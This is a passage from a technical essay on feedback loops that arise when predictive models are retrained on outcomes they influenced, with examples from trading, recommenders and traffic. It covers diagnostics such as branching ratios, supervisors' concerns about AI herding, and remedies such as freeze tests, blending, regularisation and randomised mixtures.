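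Much of this movement did not appear in market-wide figures. With fresh data, the average precision of prices changed by only about 0.4% between rounds 6 and 12. But in the last three rounds, each refit changed the positions of investors using the two main networks by 4% to 5% of their usual size. Reusing the random shocks cut these changes to less than 0.5%. A desk should therefore compare the orders that successive models would place on the same fixed inputs, because steady prices do not show that the models have settled.

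### Signs a desk can watch

**Forecast errors flip sign after each refit.** For each interval between refits, the desk averages the actual return minus the forecast. In an overshooting loop, this average alternates between positive and negative. Flips alone are weak evidence because noise can also produce them. If each model simply predicts the last interval's average return, successive errors differ in sign two times out of three even without feedback. Errors two refits apart are then unrelated, whereas in an alternating loop they tend to have the same sign, so comparing errors both one and two refits apart helps distinguish a loop from noise. Alternating errors that also grow are a much stronger warning.

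**Price impact rises with the number of similar models.** In both the dealer and crowding formulas, the multiplier grows with the number of firms on the same side. A desk can rarely count those firms, but it can compare the price moves that follow two kinds of order. An order placed at a random time moves the price by its own impact only. An order that the model recommends may arrive with many similar ones, and the price then moves by their combined impact. If the price moves five times as much after recommended orders as after random ones, about five desks of similar size may be making the same trade. News can inflate this estimate, because the news behind the signal would have moved the price even without any trades.

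A low price impact per order does not mean the loop is stable. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026) models a market where feedback grows as more firms adopt AI, even though the impact of each order falls because market makers can partly predict the firms' similar orders.

**Backtests beat live results by a growing margin.** Some gap is normal, as with recommenders, and backtests often understate trading costs. Published signals also lose predictive power once widely known. Feedback is a more likely cause if the gap widens as more capital follows the strategy. To check, the desk can run the same model with a small and a large allocation. If only the large one falls short of the backtest, the desk's own trades are probably responsible. If both do, the cause could be other firms' trades or a signal that was never real.

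One sign of an unstable loop is that positions become more alike across firms. Meng and Chen analysed the quarterly holdings that 10,957 institutional managers reported to the US securities regulator between 2013 and 2024. They combine the share of firms using AI, the correlation between the firms' signals, the strength of price feedback and price impact into a single number, which they estimate at 0.15 to 0.35. Feedback multiplies large losses by 1/(1 − this number), making them 18% to 54% larger. The formula is the sum of a series in which each round of feedback adds a fixed fraction of the one before, so the number works like a positive loop multiplier. On this estimate, the loop is still well inside the stable range.

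The estimate is uncertain because Meng and Chen infer the strength of the feedback from how long prices stay away from estimated fundamental values, and prices can stay away for many other reasons. They also found that from calm to stressed periods, the spread of returns stayed about the same among institutions using AI but rose by 41% among other institutions. That fits the idea that AI users share signals, but quarterly data cover few crises. Quarterly filings also arrive too late and too seldom to show alternation between fortnightly refits, so a trading desk can use them only to detect a slow build-up of similar positions.

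### The share of trading set off by earlier trading

The fast loop has its own measure, the branching ratio n, which is the average number of further events that one event directly triggers. Analysts estimate it by fitting a Hawkes process, a model in which every event temporarily raises the rate of new ones. If n is below 1, an event from outside leads on average to a cluster of

1 + n + n² + … = 1/(1 − n)

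events, counting itself. At n = 0.5 the cluster has 2 events, and at n = 0.95 it has 20. When the outside rate is constant, n is also the share of all events that earlier events triggered.

Researchers disagree about the value of n even for the same market. Filimonov and Sornette analysed price changes in the stock-index future involved in the flash crash and found that n rose from about 0.3 in 1998 to more than 0.7 after 2007, which they linked to the growth of automated trading. Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, found that n stayed close to 1 from 1998 to 2011. They argue that the earlier method missed slow reactions because it used windows of at most 30 minutes and assumed that each event's influence fades quickly. To test this, they applied the method to simulated data in which n was fixed at 1 and responses became faster over the years,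 as electronic trading would produce. It gave values below 1 that rose over time, much like the published trend.

Filimonov and Sornette (2013), in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, replied that changes in the market's background activity can raise the estimate of n. When they combined stretches of purely random events with different average rates, the fit gave an n near 1, although no event had triggered another. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) likewise treats an estimate of exactly 1 as a sign of changing conditions, a wrong model or a numerical problem.

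The data feed can record a single price move as several events. *Event definition and the branching ratio* (Lee, 2026) examines the combined US price feed, which merges quotes from more than a dozen exchanges. When a price moves, one exchange's update often arrives a fraction of a millisecond before another's, so the feed records two changes. In the heavily traded stocks studied, about half of all recorded changes came from these brief mismatches. Fits to the raw feed found about three times as much triggering within one second as fits that counted only prices lasting at least a millisecond. The total branching ratio also depended on how finely the fit allowed background activity to vary, while the triggering within one second did not. Lee therefore recommends reporting the average number of events triggered within a fixed time, such as one or ten seconds.

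A high ratio does not necessarily indicate trouble. *Cross-product Modelling in Continuous Intraday Electricity Markets via Hawkes Processes* (2026) estimates that about 95% of orders in a power market were reactions to earlier orders, in both calm and stressed periods. But *Extended State-dependent Hawkes Process for Limit Order Books* (2026) reports that self-excitation surges when the order book is most stressed. The findings may differ because the markets differ, or because the second study's model lets the strength of triggering depend on the state of the order book.

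A desk that retrains its models can learn more from changes in triggering at refit dates than from the level of triggering. It can measure triggering within ten seconds in the days before and after each refit, using the same feed and the same definition of an event. If triggering repeatedly jumps on refit dates but not on other dates, the new models are probably reacting more sharply to price changes, which makes the fast loop stronger. To find out whether the slow loop is unstable, the desk still has to measure b across refits.

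### What supervisors fear and have tested

Supervisors are mainly concerned that similar AI systems will sell at the same time. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a research bulletin published by the European Central Bank in May 2026, describes simulated investors who decide whether to withdraw money from a mutual fund. One group used Q-learning, a method that learns the value of each action by trial and error. All of these investors withdrew, even when the fund could have survived everyone withdrawing. Withdrawing always paid a little, while staying invested sometimes paid nothing, and each time it did, the investors lowered their estimate of its value. Once they stopped staying invested, they could no longer learn that it usually paid more, much as a recommender cannot correct its low estimate of an ad it never shows.

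The other investors were large language models, which reasoned from a written description and did not learn from results. None of them withdrew when the fund was strong. When the fund was neither strong nor weak, the models formed different beliefs about what the others would do, and their withdrawals were hard to predict. Giving each model its own slightly inaccurate information about the fund made them act more alike. The experiments show that the type of AI can determine whether a run happens. The experiments do not cover retraining on market data, since the Q-learning investors learned from payoffs in a fixed game and not from prices that their earlier versions had moved.

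The Bank of England has raised similar concerns. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (April 2026) reported that the Bank would test for herding that could amplify sell-offs. In her speech *Agents of change* (June 2026), Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, said that AI agents that respond in similar ways to the same triggers could increase volatility in a crisis. But trading firms so far mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. The Bank, the Bank for International Settlements' Innovation Hub and Germany's central bank are experimenting with simulations to learn which features of an agent cause herding.

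Breeden presented no results from these simulations and did not discuss models that retrain on prices they have influenced. Breeden did raise the possibility of market-wide limits or kill switches that would stop trading if faulty AI models caused a collapse. Such a halt would interrupt the fast loop but do little about the slow loop, because firms could use the halt to refit their models to the prices that led to it.

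## Confirming that the loop is the cause, and stopping it

The most direct way to find out whether retraining causes the swings is to stop releasing new models for a while. In a freeze test, the team keeps one model in use for several retraining periods. It still trains a new model on schedule, but stores each of these candidates instead of deploying it. If the deployed model stays at x₀ in the straight-line loop, every candidate has the same expected value,

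s + b·x₀

The candidates therefore stop swinging, however strong the feedback was. A curved retraining map also gives the same output for the same input, so a freeze stops both cycles and chaos. It doesn't show which of the two was present, but it does distinguish both from causes outside the loop.

### Reading the result of a freeze

| During the freeze | Likely cause of the swings |
|---|---|
| Outcomes and candidates both become steady | Retraining |
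| Candidates still vary, but less than before and without alternating | A stable loop that was amplifying training noise |
| Outcomes keep swinging in step with the calendar | Seasons or other outside change |
| Outcomes keep swinging in a rhythm of their own | People reacting to one another, or feedback through the model's inputs |
| Outcomes are steady, but candidates swing if each continues training from the last | Training steps that are too large |

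With a multiplier of −0.8, a freeze reduces the variance of successive models from 2.78 times the noise variance to the noise variance itself, and brings the correlation between one model and the next from −0.8 to 0. Because the swings shrink but don't vanish, it is easy to conclude wrongly that the test failed.

Outcomes can also swing under a fixed model. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020) point out in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* that deploying the same model repeatedly can make a population alternate between two states. Drivers in the earlier routing games alternate in this way without any forecast. Feedback through the model's inputs, such as recent click counts, also continues while the model is frozen.

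The last row of the table distinguishes instability caused by feedback from instability caused by step size. During a freeze, Piliouras and Yu's predictors would keep producing chaotic candidates if they had no influence and a learning rate of 0.75, but the candidates would settle if the predictors had an influence of 14 and a learning rate of 0.05.

The freeze has to last longer than both the training window and the time people take to respond to the last change. If each model trains on three months of data, the first candidates are still trained partly on outcomes that earlier models influenced. An outside disturbance might also happen to end just as the freeze begins, but coincidence becomes a much less likely explanation if the swings return when retraining resumes.

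The main drawback of freezing the deployed model is that it stops adapting to real change. It also matters which model is frozen. In the clipped loop with b = −1.2, which alternates between 0 and 1, freezing the prediction at 0 or 1 leaves a squared error of at least 1, while freezing it at 0.5 leaves a squared error of only 0.01. A team that can average two successive models should therefore freeze the average rather than whichever model is live.

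### Freezing only part of the traffic

A partial freeze does less harm than a full one, but it can hide the instability. Suppose a share f of users keeps the frozen model while the rest get retrained models, and each new model trains on everyone's data. The frozen users' data no longer respond to retraining, so the multiplier shrinks from b to (1 − f)·b. With b = −1.2 and half the users frozen, it is −0.6. Both groups then become stable, and a team comparing them would wrongly conclude that retraining made no difference.

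*Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) studies this kind of distortion in experiments where two algorithms share training data, and compares several designs that can also be used in a freeze test.

| Design | How it would work in a freeze test | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Data-diverted | Users are split at random, and each group's models train only on that group's data | Less data can harm one model more than the other |
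| Cluster-randomised | Whole clusters of similar users, such as countries, are frozen or retrained | Less precise, and clusters still overlap |
| User-corpus co-diverted | Users and items are both split, and each group sees only its own items | Less data and a smaller catalogue |
| Switchback | All users alternate between frozen and retrained periods | Effects carry over from one period to the next |

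In simulations with 100 users and 1,000 items, Brennan and colleagues found that the first three designs all reduced the bias. Splitting both users and items worked best in their main comparison and clustering worked worst, though it did not leave the models short of data. They also analysed a real experiment that promoted recently published content in some countries. In the untreated countries whose viewing overlapped most with that of treated countries, people also watched more of the new content, probably because the shared model had learned from the treated users. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from a before-and-after comparison.

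For most recommenders, data diversion is the simplest choice. The frozen and retrained groups should be the same size, with everyone else outside the test, so that a difference in training data doesn't look like an effect of the freeze.

Separate training data don't isolate a frozen model from retrained ones when their users share a road or a market. Drivers with a frozen forecast still meet congestion caused by other drivers' forecasts, so a navigation service has to freeze whole cities. A trading desk can't freeze its competitors. In Nagarajan and Ashok's formula, the retraining modulus is 2.36 for three competing bond dealers, and it is still 1.57 if one stops refitting. That dealer would see the swings continue even though retraining caused them. With only two dealers, the modulus would fall to 0.79 if one stopped, and the market would settle.

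### Blending each new model with the old one

If retraining is the cause, the remedy depends mainly on the sign of the multiplier. The table shows how three adjustments affect a loop that overshoots and one that runs away.

| Adjustment | b = −1.5 becomes | b = 1.5 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy half the new model and half the old | −0.25 | 1.25 |
| Penalise large predictions, with δ = 1 | −0.75 | 0.75 |
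| Take 40% of training data from outside the model's influence | −0.90 | 0.90 |

Blending is the least disruptive because it changes nothing about training. The team deploys a share k of the new model and keeps a share 1 − k of the current one:

x(t+1) = (1 − k)·x(t) + k·(s + b·x(t))

The multiplier becomes (1 − k) + k·b, and the stable point doesn't change. With s = 1 and b = −1.5, the stable point is 0.4. Plain retraining from 0 gives 1, −0.5, 1.75 and −1.63, which move further from 0.4 at each step. Retraining with k = 0.5 from the same start gives 0.5, 0.375, 0.406 and 0.398, which approach 0.4.

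An overshooting loop settles for any k below 2/(1 − b), which is 0.8 when b = −1.5. The best value is 1/(1 − b), or 0.4 here, because it makes the multiplier zero. Blending also works on loops that rotate. If each change is a quarter turn from the last and 10% longer, k = 0.5 shrinks deviations by about a quarter at each retrain.

Blending can't stabilize a loop whose multiplier b is above 1, because the new multiplier, 1 + k(b − 1), exceeds 1 for every positive k. In such a loop, the new model lies on the same side of the stable point as the old one but further away, so even a small step towards the new model increases the distance from the stable point. Blending only slows this divergence. With b = 1.2 and k = 0.1, the multiplier is 1.02 and deviations double every 35 retrains, which could look like stability for a year.

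When behaviour changes abruptly at a cutoff, blending shrinks the swings but doesn't end them. In the earlier example, where the outcome is 1 for predictions up to one half and 0 above it, with k = 0.1 the predictions alternate between 0.474 and 0.526 instead of 0 and 1. The squared error falls from 1 to 0.28, but the outcome still flips at every retrain.

Blending slows learning. Suppose one segment has a multiplier of −3 and another has 0.9. The first is stable only if k is below 0.5, and k = 0.4 changes its multiplier to −0.6. But the same k raises the second segment's multiplier to 0.96, so halving a deviation there takes 17 retrains instead of 7. Using a separate k for each segment avoids this. With neural networks, averaging the two models' predictions is safer than averaging their weights, although serving both models takes more compute.

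### Penalising large predictions

Regularisation can stop a runaway loop. By Hardt's earlier formula, a penalty of δ times the squared prediction divides the multiplier by 1 + δ, so retraining settles if b is below 1 + δ in size. The price is a different stable point,

s/(1 + δ − b)

For s = 1, b = 1.2 and δ = 0.5, the multiplier is 0.8 and the predictions settle at 3.33 minutes. The actual watch time is then 1 + 1.2 × 3.33 = 5 minutes, so the model underestimates it by a third. That may not matter for ranking videos, but it would matter for pricing advertisements. Hardt gives a formula for recovering the original stable point, but here that point is −5 minutes, which no platform could use because watch time can't be negative.

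If feedback is equally strong for all items, the penalty shrinks every stable prediction by the same factor, so their order stays the same. If it differs between items, the penalty can improve the order. In the earlier example, the video with a quality of 1 minute and feedback of 0.8 outranked the one with a quality of 2 minutes and feedback of 0.5 when there was no penalty. With δ = 0.5, their predictions settle at 1.43 and 2 minutes, so the better video ranks first.

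Anagnostides and colleagues object that extra regularisation may eliminate the meaningful equilibria. They don't give an example, but the theory explains why this can happen. A penalty strong enough to guarantee that retraining settles from every starting point leaves only one stable point. If the loop had several stable points before, the rest disappear, possibly including the one the team wanted.

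Suppose a carpool service predicts what share x of commuters will take part, and people join only if they expect others to. The share who join is 2x − 0.5, limited to the range 0 to 1. Without a penalty, retraining can settle with everyone taking part or with nobody taking part. A penalty of δ = 1.5 divides each new prediction by 2.5. Starting from full participation, the predictions fall to 0.4, then 0.12, then 0, and the service collapses. Hardt's reassuring results assume linear feedback, which allows only one stable point. Before adding a strong penalty, a team should therefore check whether different starting models lead to different outcomes.

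### Normalising scores

When only the ranking matters, the team can let the scores grow and rescale them before each deployment. Hardt treats the scores of all items as one long vector and divides it by its length, so that only its direction remains. The next model is then

(quality signal) × α + (deployed scores) × β

where α and β are the strengths of quality and feedback, and both vectors have length 1. Let φ be the angle between the deployed scores and the quality signal. Each retrain multiplies tan(φ/2) by at most β/(α + β). This is below 1 for any positive feedback, however strong, so the scores eventually line up with quality.

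Strong feedback makes this slow. If β is nine times α, the factor is 0.9. Scores that start at a right angle to quality contain no information about it, and after 22 retrains they are guaranteed to be within about 11 degrees of quality.

The method fails if feedback is negative. Suppose α = 1, β = −3 and the deployed scores match quality exactly. The next model is −2 times the quality signal, so its ranking is reversed after rescaling. The model after that is 4 times the quality signal, which restores the correct ranking. The ranking continues to reverse at every retrain. The method is therefore unsuitable for a platform whose users tire of popular items.

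Uneven feedback causes a different problem, which is that a worse video can score higher than a better one because its feedback is stronger. If one video has quality 1 and feedback 8, and another has quality 2 and feedback 5, their normalised scores settle at about 0.88 and 0.48. Hardt proves convergence for some kinds of uneven feedback, but only when the feedback does not itself change the direction of the quality signal.

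### Random exposure and outside data

As in Lee and Zrnic's loops, data that the model doesn't influence reduce the multiplier in proportion to their share of the training data. The loop therefore settles if that share is more than a third for b = −1.5, or more than a sixth for b = 1.2. Adding such data works for feedback of either sign, unlike blending. It also moves the stable point towards what people do without the model's influence.

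A recommender can create such data by showing random items in a small share of slots. One per cent of traffic is far below a third, but the team can give those impressions more weight in training, which adds noise. If 1% of the data gets a third of the weight, the variance of an average is nearly twelve times as high as with equal weights. Showing more random items reduces the noise but loses more clicks. The team has to keep these impressions separate from the random traffic it reserves for testing calibration.

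### When deploying less often makes matters worse

Waiting longer between retrains can destabilise a loop that was settling if people respond gradually to each model. If they respond at once, waiting makes the swings less frequent but doesn't change the multiplier.

Brown and colleagues model a population in which the data after each period are a mixture of the old data and the full response to the current model. Let a be the share that adapts in each period. If the team retrains every period on the latest data, the multiplier is

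(1 − a) + a·b

This is the blending formula, but here the blending happens because the population responds slowly. If the team waits n periods before each retrain, the old data's share shrinks to (1 − a)ⁿ and much of the damping disappears. The table uses a = 0.5 and b = −1.5.

| Periods between retrains | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.25 |
| 2 | −0.88 |
| 3 | −1.19 |
| Enough for the full response | −1.50 |

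A team that saw some alternation at two periods and responded by waiting for three would turn a stable loop into an unstable one.

In another example from Brown and colleagues, news reaches equal-sized groups at different speeds, so one group responds to the current model, another to the previous one, and so on. With three groups and linear feedback, retraining every round settles for any b between −3 and 1, while retraining only after all three groups have caught up settles only for b between −1 and 1.

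Waiting longer between retrainings helps when people overreact at first and then calm down. Suppose the full response has b = −0.5, but a change in the model at first produces one and a half times its eventual effect, followed by a damped swing. Retraining every period can then have a multiplier of −1.25, while waiting for the swing to fade gives −0.5. Freezing the model shows which case applies, because the team can see whether outcomes approach their new level gradually or overshoot it.

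Waiting can also reduce the number of retrains. Brown and colleagues simulated three groups of loan applicants with the same credit data as Perdomo and colleagues. At the two weaker levels of feedback, the model settled after fewer retrains when they waited for all groups to respond. But waiting took more elapsed time at every level tested, and at the strongest level accuracy also improved much more slowly.

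### Randomising over past models

If no single model is stable, or finding one is PPAD-hard, the team can deploy a random mixture of models. Farina and Perdomo call a mixture stable if no single model would have lowered the average loss by more than a tolerance ε on the data that the mixture produces.

Their first method relies on regret, which is the total loss of the models a team deployed minus that of the best fixed model in hindsight. Some training rules keep the average regret close to zero even if an opponent picks the data after seeing each model, so they work however people respond. Farina and Perdomo prove that an equal mixture of all the models such a rule deploys is stable to within the average regret.

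One such rule, for strongly convex losses, is to retrain on all past data instead of only the latest. In the cutoff example, starting from 0, it gives

0, 1, 0.5, 0.667, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.571, …

The predictions approach one half, the best possible prediction here, although the outcome still flips every time. However, for squared error with one parameter between 0 and 1, the bound guarantees a tolerance of 0.01 only after about 765 deployments, or 29 years of fortnightly releases.

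Their second method needs only about d·log(1/ε) deployments for a model with d parameters, ignoring smaller factors. It works by elimination:

1. Deploy a model near the centre of the region of possible models.
2. Use the resulting data to estimate the direction in which the loss falls.
3. Discard the part of the region that lies in the opposite direction, and repeat until very little is left.
4. Calculate how much weight to give each deployed model, which needs no further deployments.

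In the cutoff example, the method deploys 0.5, 0.75, 0.625, 0.563, 0.531 and 0.516. An equal mixture of the first and last of these is stable to within 0.008. Farina and Perdomo also prove that no method can do much better when the tolerance is small.

The number of parameters, d, remains an obstacle. For a tolerance of 0.001, d·log(1/ε) is about 69 with 10 parameters and 6,900 with 1,000. The search also picks models for how informative they are rather than how good they are, so users may see poor predictions during the search. Both methods need a convex loss, which rules out most neural networks. For one non-convex loss, Farina and Perdomo show that every mixture misses stability by at least 0.25.

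A mixture of models can be stable on average while the deployed model keeps changing. In an example from Farina and Perdomo, the model is a number θ between −1 and 1. The outcome z is 1 if θ is zero or positive and −1 if it is negative, and the loss is 1 + z·θ. If a team alternates between θ = 0.01 and θ = −0.01, its average loss is 1.01. The outcomes average zero over both periods, so any fixed model would have had an average loss of 1 on the same outcomes. The equal mixture of the two models is therefore stable to within 0.01. But whenever 0.01 is in use, retraining on the latest data would choose −1, which has a loss of 0 on those data. Neither model is close to stable alone, and the outcome flips between 1 and −1 for as long as the team keeps switching.

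The team can avoid these swings by choosing between the models at random for each person. About half the population then gets each model, and the overall data stay steady. However, two identical people may get different predictions, which could be hard to justify in lending or medicine. The method also works only if each person responds just to their own prediction. In traffic or trading, everyone's outcome depends on the mix of models in use, so the data for each model don't match what it would produce if used alone.

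The guarantee is even weaker when the response is gradual. In that case, Farina and Perdomo prove only that the sequence of deployed models did nearly as well as the best fixed model on the same data. They don't prove that the team could draw from those models again and get the same result.

### Verifying recovery and resuming

To confirm recovery, the team should measure the multiplier again rather than rely on seeing smaller changes on a chart, because blending with a small k makes every change small, even in a loop that is diverging. The end of a freeze is a good time to measure it. Candidates trained during the freeze all estimate the same value, so averaging them removes much of the noise.

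1. **Average the candidates.** Suppose the frozen model predicts 5 minutes for a segment and the candidates average 6.
2. **Release one blend and freeze again.** With k = 0.4, the new deployed prediction is 5.4. The team waits until the training window contains only data from this model and people have finished responding.
3. **Compare the movements.** If the new candidates average 5.4, they have moved by −0.6 while the deployed prediction moved by 0.4, so b is −1.5. The candidates also match the deployed model, which means that it is at its stable point.
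4. **Check the margin of error.** If single candidates vary by 0.1 and the team averages four independent ones in each freeze, the standard error of b is about 0.18. With k = 0.4, an error of twice that size in either direction would still leave the blended multiplier within 0.15 of zero.

Regular retraining can resume when the multiplier with the remedy in place has an absolute value well below 1 for every important segment, even after allowing for error. A limit of 0.7 would leave some room for feedback to strengthen. If b itself is 1 or more, blending won't help, and the team needs a penalty, normalised scores or outside data before it resumes retraining.

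Restarting in one region or segment, from a model close to the stable point, is safer. Some loops have both a stable point and a lasting cycle, and a large jump at the restart could set off the cycle again. After a few retrains, the team can apply a small known shock and check that it fades at the expected rate. Changes between successive models should also shrink until they are no larger than the differences between copies trained on separate samples. Because a loop can settle on a poor model, the team can also check that errors on randomly exposed traffic stay level or fall.

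The team should decide in advance what would trigger another freeze, such as three successive changes that alternate in direction and grow larger. It should keep the frozen model ready to redeploy and leave the remedy in place for at least a year, since a shorter period could miss a seasonal rise in feedback.
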